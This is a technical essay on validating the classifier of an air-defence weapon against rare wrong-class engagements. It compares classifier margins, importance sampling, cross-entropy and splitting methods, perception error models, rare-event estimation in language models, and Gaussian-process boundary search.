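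A related result holds whatever the shape of the errors. If a system makes errors at some rate in Gaussian noise, at least half of all noisy inputs lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate) of an error. A half-space puts the errors as far as possible from the typical noisy input for a given error rate. A tester can therefore use the formula as an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy input to the nearest error, but it doesn't limit the distance from the clean input at the centre.

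Noise in the field also need not be Gaussian or independent across components. Radar clutter often has more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, lists changes in the target's pose, partial concealment and electronic jamming among the conditions a recogniser has to withstand. A tester who measures the distance for one kind of disturbance may learn little about the others. Ford and colleagues also tested a network that other researchers had trained to resist small deliberate changes. Its accuracy on images with a severe loss of contrast was 55 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the ordinary network.

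*AVID* (2026) measures how well visible-light and infrared images separate birds from drones when the target is tiny. It uses statistical distributions fitted to the images to calculate an upper bound on how often the best possible classifier would confuse the two. On clean images, the bound was 0.148 for visible light and 0.162 for infrared. Severe speckle noise raised these to 0.375 and 0.222, but under severe Gaussian blur visible light was again slightly better, at 0.186 against 0.204. A search that varies only noise could therefore mislead the tester about which sensor brings the system closer to a misclassification.

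### Adding up the frames of a track

Each margin so far was for a single input, but a weapon classifies a track from many radar returns or video frames. The search therefore has to follow the quantity the system uses to label the whole track.

One common method multiplies each class's probabilities across successive frames, then rescales the products to sum to 1. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) does this for animals in video, assuming that the frames are independent given the true class. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, and within a frame, the difference between two classes' log probabilities equals the difference between their raw scores. The track's score gap between "airliner" and "missile" is therefore the sum of the gaps in its frames.

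Suppose six frames of an airliner give gaps of +6, +4, −3, −2, −3 and −3, and "fighter" is never a serious candidate. The running total is 6, 10, 7, 5, 2 and −1. The network alone would have chosen "missile" in the third frame, but the track keeps the label "airliner" until the sixth. If the tester scored the run by its worst single frame, the score would reach −3 in the third frame and stay there while the system got closer to firing, which would bring back part of the plateau. The lowest running total keeps falling over those frames and becomes negative only when the track's label changes.

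Adding up the gaps across frames protects against brief errors but can make persistent ones worse. If an odd reflection gives a gap of −0.5 in twenty consecutive frames, the total is −10, and the system's confidence in "missile" exceeds 99.99 per cent, even though it has counted one piece of evidence twenty times. A search that draws fresh noise for every frame will rarely produce such a run, so the generator must also produce disturbances that last for many frames.

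High initial confidence does not guarantee safety either. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test at 10 miles per hour in which a person partly blocked the view. The system's confidence began high, then reversed and became inconsistent over time, which led to an unsafe condition.

Bhutia and colleagues measured how much combining classifiers helps with aerial targets. Three classifiers assessed simulated 20-second tracks one second at a time. The best single classifier labelled 81 per cent of the one-second segments correctly. Combining all three and carrying belief forward in time with a standard rule raised this to 85 per cent. The researchers' own rule reached 88 per cent. When the evidence conflicts, their rule moves belief to an explicit "bomber or airliner" category, or to a similar one for military and civilian helicopters.

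The researchers count such an answer as correct if it includes the true class, so some of the improvement may come from vaguer answers rather than better ones. A weapons tester also needs to include the vague category in the fire margin. In the researchers' scheme for judging intent, airliners are in the threat level for unarmed aircraft, while "bomber or airliner" is one level higher. An airliner that flies straight at the observing aircraft would count as suspicious, but if the classifier can't tell whether it is a bomber, the same behaviour can count as hostile. A weapon that fires at hostile tracks could therefore fire at an airliner even if the classifier never preferred "bomber".

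Bhutia and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the rescaled inputs. Accuracy fell from 87.5 per cent without noise to 85.9 per cent at σ = 0.3 and 72.6 per cent at σ = 0.7. These figures can't be put into the half-space formula, which applies to a single input that the classifier labels correctly without noise. They are averages over many tracks, and the classifier was wrong one time in eight even without noise. To estimate distances, the researchers would have to report error rates for each track.

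### When only the label is visible

A supplier may give testers a sealed system that outputs only a label. Testers can still estimate the distance to the boundary in at least three ways.

The half-space formula is one of them, because an error rate requires only labels. On path A, the tester could amplify the disturbance until failures become common. At σ = 2.5, about 2.9 per cent of runs fail, so 1,000 runs would produce about 29 failures, and the formula gives a distance of 2.5 × 1.9 = 4.75. By chance, the number of failures could easily be anywhere from 18 to 39, which corresponds to distances between about 5.2 and 4.4. At the normal noise level, these distances imply failure rates from 1 in 12 million to 5 in a million, so even with a perfectly flat boundary, a modest error in the distance causes a large error in the probability. In the third view, the tester also makes failures more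 common, but corrects for the change without assuming any particular boundary shape.

Testers who have the classifier's scores can also use amplified noise as a check. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences against deliberate manipulation that had seemed to work because searches found no errors. The defences had only flattened the slope that the searches were following, and the defended networks did no better in random noise than before. If a weapon's classifier seems safe because a search on its margin has stalled, a test in noise may likewise show that the search stalled only because the slope was flat.

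If the tester already knows one safe run and one failing run, bisection takes fewer runs. The tester tries the midpoint between them, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats. Starting from z = 0 and z = 6, ten runs locate the threshold on path A to within about 0.006. But with many inputs, bisection finds the boundary only along the line between the two runs, and a nearer part of the boundary may lie in another direction. Bisection also needs a failing run to start from, and the purpose of the search is to find one.

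The remaining option is to sample the inputs evenly, record the labels and interpolate between them to get a rough map of where the classifier errs. The best-known closed-loop study in this area analysed its classifier this way.

### Searching the classifier and the controller together

A wrong label does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, took this into account for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. Radar detects obstacles within 30 metres, and beyond that the car relies on a camera and an image classifier. The rule is that the car must not hit a stationary vehicle ahead. The search space includes every possible camera image, which is far too much to sample directly, so the researchers divided the work:

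1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and find the combinations of starting speed and distance for which the car stops in time.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and repeat.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. In this region of uncertainty, the outcome depends on the classifier.
4. Search for images that the real classifier gets wrong, within this region only.
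5. Run the complete system on those images to see whether the car crashes.

For the fourth step, they generated road scenes from three numbers: the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. They spread 1,000 samples evenly over these, recorded whether the classifier detected a car, and interpolated. On 300 further scenes, the interpolated result differed from the classifier's output in 8.7 per cent of cases for AlexNet and 17.3 per cent for Inception-v3, the two networks they tested.

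The map was good enough to find crashes. At a starting speed of 25 miles per hour and a distance of 40 metres, a dim picture with the vehicle near the middle of the road gave a robustness of −24.60. Other misclassifications were harmless. At 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, for example, the car still stopped in time, with a robustness of +9.93. In one crash at 31 miles per hour, moving the other vehicle to the side of the road let the classifier recognise it, and the robustness changed from −24.38 to +12.41. For Inception-v3, the map showed an isolated error among correct labels, but it occurred at about 5 metres, where the car was using its radar anyway.

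In a second experiment, a car had to brake for cows in a driving simulator. The network classified 95 per cent of its validation images correctly. As before, sampling three properties of the scene revealed a cluster of errors and an isolated error. Most of the misclassified images led to a collision.

Dreossi and colleagues worked from labels alone, without the classifier's margin, and mentioned lowering the classifier's confidence as future work. Their rule also has a continuous margin, because closeness to a collision can be measured as a distance. The study therefore supports dividing up the search more than the second view's choice of objective.

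The division should carry over to weapons quite well. With a classifier that is always right, the invented air-defence system never fires on the airliner. With one that always outputs "missile", it fires whenever the airliner's path comes within 10 kilometres of a defended site and its range drops to 40 kilometres. The tester would then search for low fire margins only among those flight paths, instead of wasting simulations on misclassified airliners that the system would never engage.

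Newer work on systems with learned perception gives some reason to doubt that a margin is always worth the trouble. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model that generates what the controller would see in each state. Uniformly sampling the starting states and the model's random inputs was enough to find most of the failing runs. As with the gear rules, sampling without a margin works when failures are common, but a margin should matter more when they are as rare as path A.

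Other researchers calculate with error rates instead of searching. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the sensor and the network with a table of error probabilities for each environmental condition, and combines the table with the controller to form a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses a similar chain to calculate the probability that the whole system obeys a temporal-logic rule. Neither method needs a slope, but both require the rate at which the classifier makes each mistake. If it labels an airliner "missile" once in a million scenarios, a test set of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no such case, and the table will list its probability as zero.

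For weapons, *White paper* (2026), on the transfer of civilian research to defence, suggests applying OpenSBT, a search tool for automated driving, to a target-identification model. Engineers have used OpenSBT to test emergency braking in two simulators. The paper proposes replacing collision distance with jamming or spoofing as the search objective. But jamming is an input the search would vary, and it doesn't measure how close the system came to a wrong label. The fire margin could provide that measure on path A.

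The classifier's margin would not help on path B, where the classifier is confident and correct but the data link attaches its label to the wrong track. The always-wrong step of Dreossi and colleagues covers this case if the tester forces the wrong label onto the track after the classifier and the link. That step would identify the flight paths on which a label swap is dangerous, and the tester would then have to search the link for the conditions that cause one.

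## Third view: sample toward the failure and estimate its probability

A wrong-class engagement has no margin, but testers can estimate its probability, P_fail, without one. On the third view, they should therefore keep the pass-or-fail result and change which scenarios they run. They draw scenarios from a distribution that makes failures common, then weight each failure to correct for the changed distribution.

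A score is still useful in the third view, but it only influences which scenarios the tester draws. The monitor determines whether a run counts as a failure. A poor score makes the estimate noisier, sometimes too noisy to use, but it is still an estimate of the probability of a real wrong-class engagement. In the first two views, the optimiser minimises the score itself, so a misleading score sends the search to the wrong place.

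Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) relied on this separation in structural engineering. They fitted a statistical model to some runs of a computationally demanding simulation and used its predictions to choose further runs, but they counted failures with the simulation itself. Averaging the model's predictions would have taken less computation, but they argue that the result would have mixed the chance of failure with the model's uncertainty about where failures lie, with no way to separate the two afterwards.

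### Weighting the failures

Let I(x) be 1 if the disturbances x make a run fail and 0 if they don't. When x comes from the operational distribution p, the failure probability is the average of I(x):

P_fail = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx.

Now multiply and divide by a second distribution q, called the proposal distribution:

P_fail = ∫ I(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx.

The integral has the same value as before, but it is now the average of I(x) p(x)/q(x) when x comes from q. A tester can therefore draw N scenarios from q, run them and calculate

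estimate = (1/N) · sum of I(x) p(x)/q(x) over the N runs.

This is importance sampling, and the ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of a run. If a scenario occurs 1,000 times as often under q as it would in service, its weight is 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average for any q that gives some probability to every failure that can happen under p. If q gives a failure zero probability, the failure never appears in the campaign, and weighting can't correct for its absence.

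How far a single estimate strays from the average depends on q. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give its variance as

variance = (1/N) · ( average of I(x) p(x)²/q(x)² under q − P_fail² ).

The variance is zero if the tester draws from

q*(x) = I(x) p(x) / P_fail.

The distribution q* is the failure distribution, which is the operational distribution restricted to runs that fail. Every draw from it fails and has a weight of exactly P_fail, so a single run would be enough to find P_fail. But the formula for q* contains P_fail, and using it requires knowing in advance which scenarios fail. Practical methods therefore try to approximate q*. Some train diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, to produce failures.

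### Path A in 540 runs

On path A, where the airliner gets the wrong label if the sensor disturbance z exceeds 4.75, the gain is easy to calculate. The exact failure probability is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. With direct sampling, which means drawing from p without any weights, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(N·P_fail). For a relative error of 10 per cent the tester needs

N = 1 / (0.1² × 1.02 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 98 million,

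or about 10⁸ runs.

Suppose the tester instead draws z from a normal distribution with mean 4.75 and the same standard deviation of 1. Half of the draws now exceed the threshold. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight

w(z) = p(z)/q(z) = e^(−4.75z + 4.75²/2).

A failure right at the threshold has a weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one at z = 5.75 has a weight of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The variance formula needs the average of I·w² under q. One of the two factors of w turns q back into p, and completing the square in the exponent does the rest:

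∫ w(z)² q(z) dz = ∫ w(z) p(z) dz = e^(4.75²) · Φ(−9.5) ≈ 6.60 × 10⁻¹²,

where both integrals run from 4.75 upwards. Dividing by P_fail², which is 1.03 × 10⁻¹², gives 6.38. Subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.38 for one run, or 5.38/N for N runs. A relative error of 10 per cent means a relative variance of 0.01, so N is about 540. That is roughly 180,000 times fewer runs than direct sampling needs.

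Shifting the mean of a normal distribution is the simplest case of exponential tilting, and it works well here because larger values of z always bring the run closer to failure.

### When more failures make a worse estimate

Shifting the mean too far increases the number of runs needed. With a mean of 8, 99.9 per cent of draws exceed the threshold and produce a failure, but the same calculation gives a relative variance of about 940 per run, so the tester needs about 94,000 runs instead of 540.

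Most of these draws land near z = 8, far beyond the values that cause failures in service. Their weights are around 10⁻¹⁴, so they add almost nothing to the estimate, and the result depends on the few draws that fall near z = 4.75. A typical campaign of 100 runs would give an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, 20 times too low, and most of that would come from a single run. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. It is dangerous because almost every run produces a failure, so the campaign looks like a success.

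The proposal that shifts z to 4.75 does not make path B, the identity swap in the data link, any more likely. Swaps still occur in 1 run in 10,000, so a campaign of 540 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. If one did occur, it would typically get a weight of about 10⁻⁵, because the weight reflects the unlikely value of z even though z had nothing to do with the failure. The tester would estimate P_fail at about 1 in a million, give or take 10 per cent, when it is really about 1 in 10,000.

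A tester who suspects the link can solve this with a second campaign in which z keeps its ordinary distribution, the link swaps identities in half of the runs, and each failure from a swap gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The tester then needs only 100 runs to estimate path B's probability to within 10 per cent, compared with about a million for direct sampling. This method needs no score, because the disturbance is a yes-or-no event whose probability the tester can raise directly, but as with rewriting the rule, the tester has to think of the link first.

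### Approaching the failure in stages

On path A, the tester knew where to put the mean. In a real system nobody knows where the threshold is, or which combination of many disturbances leads to it, so the proposal has to be learned from the runs. The cross-entropy method does this in stages:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, starting with p itself.
2. Rank the runs by score and set a temporary threshold that only the few per cent closest to failure pass.
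3. Fit a new proposal to those runs, weighting each by p/q.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one. Then draw a fresh batch to estimate P_fail.

Suppose the score on path A is 4.75 − z, each batch has 1,000 runs, and the temporary threshold keeps the 5 per cent of runs closest to failure. On average, the first threshold is at z = 1.64 and the new proposal has a mean of 2.06. The second threshold is at 3.71, which moves the mean to 3.95. About a fifth of the runs in the third batch then fail, and the third fit moves the mean to 4.94. After these 3,000 runs, the proposal is about as good as the one in the calculation above.

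The cross-entropy method is limited by the family of distributions it fits. For example, a single bell curve can't cover two separate groups of failures without also covering the safe space between them.

Multilevel splitting avoids choosing a family. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe its adaptive form, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones:

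P_fail = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the last level).

With levels at z = 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, each factor on path A is about one tenth, and multiplying all six gives 1 in a million. At each level, the tester discards the runs that fell short, copies the survivors to refill the population, and makes small random changes to the copies. The tester keeps a change only if the run stays above the current level and the change passes an acceptance rule that keeps the population consistent with p.

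If the copies became fully independent after these changes, the relative variance would be about 54/N with N runs at each level. A 10 per cent error would then take about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,000 in total. Copies are never fully independent, so the method takes more runs than this, but still thousands of times fewer than direct sampling.

### Why both methods stall on a bare indicator

Both methods rank the runs that did not fail. If the score on path A has only the values +1 and −1, a first batch of 1,000 runs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a failure. Without one, all the runs tie, and there is no closest 5 per cent. If the cross-entropy method keeps every tied run, the new proposal is p again. If it keeps a random selection, the proposal changes at random, and if it keeps only real failures, it has nothing to fit. Splitting has only one level left, the failure itself,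 so its product has a single factor, P_fail, and the method becomes direct sampling.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) object in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that multi-level versions of the cross-entropy method rely on a real-valued output and a failure threshold, so testers can't use them effectively on a system that returns only pass or fail. One of the systems they tested was a neural network that detects runways, with a missed runway as the failure. Population Monte Carlo, which repeatedly adapts a set of proposals, accepts yes-or-no outputs, but such methods often need many runs.

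I think the objection is correct about how these methods guide sampling toward failures, but it doesn't affect the estimator, because the importance-sampling formula doesn't require a graded result. A tester who can read the classifier's scores can rank the safe runs by the fire margin (the highest hold-fire class score minus the highest firing class score) and count only real wrong-class engagements in the final estimate. The third view then depends on the second to guide its sampling. A tester who sees only labels has to get the proposal distribution from somewhere else. Moss and colleagues get it from a model fitted to the pass and fail results, which is the fourth view's approach.

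### A braking test with very rare crashes

The most informative experiment for a weapons tester comes from Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models*. They wanted to know how often a car with a camera-based obstacle detector would hit the car in front. The detector had learned from real photographs, and simulated images differ enough from these that its errors in a simulator would be a poor guide to its errors on a road.

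They replaced the camera and the detector with a perception error model, which takes a description of the scene and returns the probability that the real detector would notice the obstacle. For this model, they trained a small neural network on 37,498 labelled obstacles from KITTI, a collection of real traffic images. The network's inputs were 14 numbers describing the type of vehicle, how much of it was hidden, its position and its rotation. The simulator never has to render an image, so each run takes much less computation.

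In the test, two cars travel at 70 kilometres per hour, 15 metres apart, and the front car stops abruptly. The car behind brakes if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. A run lasts 100 steps of 0.05 seconds and counts as a crash if the cars come within 2 metres of each other. Only the detector's hits and misses are random, so a crash requires a long series of misses at the wrong time.

The proposal was a second small network that takes the distance between the cars and returns a probability of detection. Innes and Ramamoorthy first trained it to imitate the perception error model, then improved it in ten cross-entropy stages of 100 runs each. Because such a proposal depends on the current state, it can leave the probability of a miss unchanged while the cars are far apart and raise it only when a miss matters. This would be hard to do with a proposal defined over the whole run at once.

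Weight degeneracy was also a problem during learning. A run's weight is the product of 100 ratios, one per step, so weights in a batch can differ by many orders of magnitude, and the runs that would move the proposal closer to a crash may have almost no effect on the fit. The researchers raised each weight to the power 0.1 while fitting the proposal, which reduces a ratio of 10²⁰ between two weights to 100. They used the unaltered weights for the final estimate.

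They compared the result with direct sampling and with a naive proposal in which the detector notices the obstacle half the time, regardless of distance. The probabilities are averages over ten repetitions.

| Sampling method | Runs in the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive, 50 per cent detection | 100 | 77 | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive, 50 per cent detection | 1,000 | 748 | 4.75 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
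| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5.02 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The learned proposal behaved as intended. At safe distances it detected the obstacle between 98 and 99.9 per cent of the time, as the original model did. Its detection rate fell gradually as the cars approached the point where a failure to brake would cause a crash.

A score based on the distance between the cars steered the learning, so this experiment does not show that the method works without a continuous margin. Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried two other robustness scores based on that distance, which average over time instead of using only the closest moment. With these scores, the final estimates were 6.76 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.01 × 10⁻¹⁵, close to the original, although the proposals differed at intermediate stages.

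### Which estimate to believe

The naive and adaptive estimates differ by a factor of about 10³³, even though both use the same formula and would be right on average over enough repetitions. In most of the naive proposal's crashes, the simulated detector misses the obstacle at random moments when the real detector would almost certainly see it. The average crash from the adaptive proposal was about 10⁶⁹ times as probable under the perception error model as the average crash from the naive proposal.

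The naive estimate had a standard error of 4.69 × 10⁻⁴⁹, or 18 per cent of its value, so a tester who had only this result could easily mistake it for an accurate one. The standard error is calculated from the same runs as the estimate, so it can't reflect the rare, heavily weighted runs that the campaign has not yet produced. A better warning sign is that the estimate grew about 18,000-fold when the number of runs grew tenfold, whereas an estimate that had settled would barely have changed.

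There is also a general reason to prefer the larger of two such estimates. An importance-sampling estimate can't be negative, and its average over repeated campaigns is the true value. The chance that it is 100 or more times the true value is therefore at most 1%, since otherwise its average would be too high. No similar limit applies to underestimates. The adaptive estimate is thus good evidence that the crash probability in this model is above 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but weak evidence that it isn't much higher than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The estimate's standard error was 3.83 × 10⁻¹⁵, about three quarters of its value, which is roughly what we would expect if one or two of the ten repetitions had supplied most of the total.

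A low estimate for a weapon therefore needs more support than a high one. The tester can repeat the campaign with a different proposal, increase the number of runs to see if the estimate climbs, and check what share of the total comes from the run with the largest weight. None of these checks would have revealed path B in a campaign that never disturbed the data link.

### What the perception error model left out

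An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ can be accurate for the model and still be far too low for the car. The model was only moderately good at predicting when the detector would fail, scoring 0.777 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their 14 inputs omit weather, time of day and reflections from the road, which also affect detection.

They also acknowledge that the model doesn't produce false positives. It learned from obstacles that were really there, so it can miss a car but can't report one on an empty road. This leaves out needless stops when testing braking, and for a weapon it would leave out clutter that the system reports as a missile, which is one of the failures the tester most wants to find. To cover an airliner that the system labels "missile", the model would need to return a probability for every possible label, not just for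 detection, and the tester would need enough recorded errors to fit those probabilities.

The third omission has the largest effect on the numbers. The model treats the detector's errors in different frames as independent, given the state of the scene. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time and must miss an obstacle in 20 frames in a row to cause a crash. Under this assumption, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

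Suppose instead that in 1 run in 1,000, low sun blinds the camera and the detector misses 90 per cent of the frames in that run. Its overall accuracy could still be 99 per cent, but the probability of 20 misses in a row would be at least 0.001 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1 in 8,000. Two detectors with the same accuracy per frame can therefore differ by a factor of about 10³⁶ in how often they cause a crash.

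A radar track has the same weakness, because an odd reflection can persist for many frames. Before estimating the probability of a wrong-class engagement, testers should measure how often errors in neighbouring frames occur together. If they can't, an estimate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ mostly reflects the assumption of independence.

### Rare words from language models

The failure in the braking test had a continuous margin. Language models are a closer analogy to a classifier that outputs a wrong label. Given a text, a language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest score. A model outputting a particular token is therefore the same kind of event as a classifier outputting "missile".

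*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines the general problem as estimating how often a model's outputs have a given yes-or-no property when its inputs are drawn from a given distribution, even if the property is too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton turned this problem into a benchmark in 2024, which Parulekar and Liu describe and reuse. The benchmark has three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions in which every token is drawn independently. To learn the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution. The target tokens have probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

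Wu and Hilton introduced two kinds of method. The first is importance sampling over the input text, which favours inputs that raise the target token's score. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, works on activations, the numbers the model computes just before its scores. It splits each recorded activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. Thus n recorded activations give n² combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the originals did. The method assumes the two parts are independent.

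When Parulekar and Liu compared the methods, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because none of the inputs it sampled produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition always gave a positive estimate but tended to overestimate, more so for rarer tokens.

Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. The score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. If "missile" is the only firing class, this is the fire margin with its sign reversed. The search starts from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to recorded activations and raises the required score in stages until the target token scores highest. This is good evidence that a margin can guide splitting towards a categorical event while the estimate still counts the event itself.

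The estimates were less biased than those of the earlier methods, but their errors varied a lot from token to token. The spread was 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or about 4-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the estimator. A very small part of it comes from the reference values, since a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

The best method depended on how the researchers penalised errors. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do best because it tended to overestimate. A weapons tester may have good reason to prefer an estimator that errs on the high side.

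These results carry over to weapons only in part. The models are tiny, and their inputs are random strings of tokens instead of natural text. Parulekar and Liu also point out that a sampler working with activations may find an internal state that no real input can produce. For a weapon, that would be a misclassification that no radar return could cause, so the tester would have to look for a matching scenario before treating it as a failure.

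### Better proposals and other ways to count

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of harmful answers, which involve many tokens in sequence. Its method builds a proposal by altering the model's activations so that harmful answers are more frequent, then weights each answer back to the original model. To keep the weights from varying too much, the method can take only the first few tokens from the altered model and let the original one finish. The later tokens then have the same probability under p and q, so they leave the weight unchanged. Like the braking proposal, this one departs from normal behaviour only for part of the run. A weapons tester could similarly disturb only the frames that settle a track's label.

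*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of a proposal, and shifts effort during generation towards the more informative unfinished answers. Such methods usually copy a promising partial run and divide its weight among the copies, which keeps the estimate right on average. In an air-defence simulation, the copies could start from moments when the track's running total was close to switching to "missile", so the simulator would need to save its state and resume from it.

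*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from smaller tests, using extreme value statistics to predict how often a behaviour will appear at the scale of deployment. This could suit a failure like path A, which becomes gradually more likely as conditions get worse. It would probably miss path B if no test scenario had come near a swap, because the test results would contain no sign of it.

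*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between estimating rare events and exploring them, which means finding out what they are like. Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, shows that the best proposal distribution for finding an example of a rare event can be a bad one for estimating the event's probability. The paper isn't about language models, and it uses a very simple example in which a source produces long sequences of ones and zeros, with each digit having a 0.8 probability of being 1. A sequence counts as a rare event if at most 60 per cent of its digits are ones, or if between 97 and 99 per cent are.

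Under the theory, the recommended proposal for estimation produces 60 per cent ones. For discovery, Cohen wants examples that are as unsurprising as possible under the original source, which leads to a proposal that produces 99 per cent ones. Both find a rare event in about two draws. Under the original source, any one sequence of 100 digits with 99 ones is about 3 × 10²³ times as probable as any one with 60. But there are so many more sequences with 60 ones that those with 60 or fewer make up about 86 per cent of the rare events. The discovery proposal almost never produces them, so an estimate based on it misses most of the probability.

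## Fourth view: search with pass or fail results alone

An invented score guides the search by a guess about how the system fails. A poor guess made ATheNA slower than random sampling on the fourth-gear rule, and a search on the fire margin would miss the identity swaps of path B. On the fourth view, testers should therefore drop the substitute score and let the search learn from pass and fail results alone.

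A few hundred pass or fail results spread over the inputs show where failures cluster and where passes change to failures, though a single pass doesn't show which direction to search. A boundary model, which is a statistical model trained on these results, can then predict the outcome of scenarios that nobody has run and identify the ones worth running.

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, adds two arguments from work on underwater vehicles. Objective functions are hard to design and usually suit only one system. Optimisers also tend to return the most extreme cases, whereas a tester wants to find every place where the system's behaviour changes.

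A fitted model still relies on the assumption that similar scenarios usually have the same outcome. This assumption is weaker than the one in a hand-written score, but it can be wrong. For example, Dreossi and colleagues found an isolated error among correct labels.

### Three rules for choosing the next test

Bayesian safety validation, the method of Moss and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process as its fitted model. For any untested scenario, a Gaussian process gives a predicted value and a standard deviation, which grows with the distance from earlier tests. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the result at one scenario x influences the prediction at another, x′:

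k(x, x′) = s² e^(−|x − x′|/ℓ).

Here s sets the overall size of the variation, and ℓ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance.

A Gaussian process predicts numbers of any size, so the method first converts passes and failures to an unbounded scale. It assigns a failure probability of ε to a pass and 1 − ε to a failure, where ε is small, and takes the logarithm of the odds. With ε = 0.01, a pass becomes −4.6 and a failure +4.6. After fitting these numbers, the method converts the predictions back into probabilities. Far from any test, the prediction returns to zero, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.5, so the method treats untested regions as unknown rather than safe.

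In each round, the method runs three new tests and refits the model. With f(x) for the predicted failure probability and σ(x) for the standard deviation, it chooses the tests as follows:

1. Explore uncertainty: run the scenario with the largest σ(x).
2. Refine the boundary: run the scenario with the largest f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x). The product is largest where f(x) is 0.5, which is where the model predicts the boundary between passing and failing.
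3. Sample likely failures: draw a scenario from the operational distribution p, restricted to the region where f(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5.

The rules for exploring and refining also multiply each scenario's score by p(x) raised to a power that shrinks each round. Early tests therefore favour scenarios that are common in service, while later ones cover the search space more evenly.

Suppose the search on path A covers z from 0 to 6, and the tester has already seen a pass at 0 and a failure at 6. With this kernel, the prediction crosses 0.5 exactly halfway between neighbouring tests with opposite results. If we ignore the weighting by p, the boundary rule therefore selects z = 3, which passes, and then 4.5, 5.25, 4.875, 4.6875 and 4.78125. After these eight runs, the model estimates a threshold of about 4.73 and a failure probability of 1.10 in a million, which is 8 per cent too high.

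This is the bisection from the second view, but the model also works with several inputs, where the boundary is a curve or a surface. The model needed eight runs, while importance sampling needed about 540 for similar accuracy. It needs fewer runs because it assumes there is only one threshold between 0 and 6. If the classifier also failed whenever z was between 1 and 1.001, that failure would be more than 200 times as probable as path A, and none of the eight runs would have found it.

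Moss and colleagues tested how much each rule contributes on a made-up problem with two separate square regions of failure. With 90 runs, all three rules together estimated the failure probability with an average error of 3.6 per cent. Boundary refinement alone was off by 94 per cent, because without exploration it can spend all its runs on one region. Exploration alone was off by 4.4 per cent, so it seems to account for most of the estimate's accuracy. But only 4 per cent of its runs ended in failure, compared with 30 per cent for the three rules together, so it would give engineers far fewer failures to study.

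### The runway detector

The main real system in the study was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's forward camera. A flight simulator generated the images from the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). In the operational distribution, most approaches were close to 3 degrees, and short distances were more likely than long ones. A run failed if the network missed the runway.

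Of 999 runs, 571 failed. The estimated failure probability settled at 5.8 × 10⁻³ after just over 400 runs. Direct sampling would have produced only about 6 failures in 999 runs, too few for a precise estimate. The researchers reported in 2023 that the method was helping to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

The estimate did not come from counting the 571 failures. For systems that always give the same result in the same scenario, the method lays a fine grid over the inputs, 500 by 500 in this case, and calculates

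P_fail ≈ (sum of p(x) over grid points where f(x) ≥ 0.5) / (sum of p(x) over all grid points).

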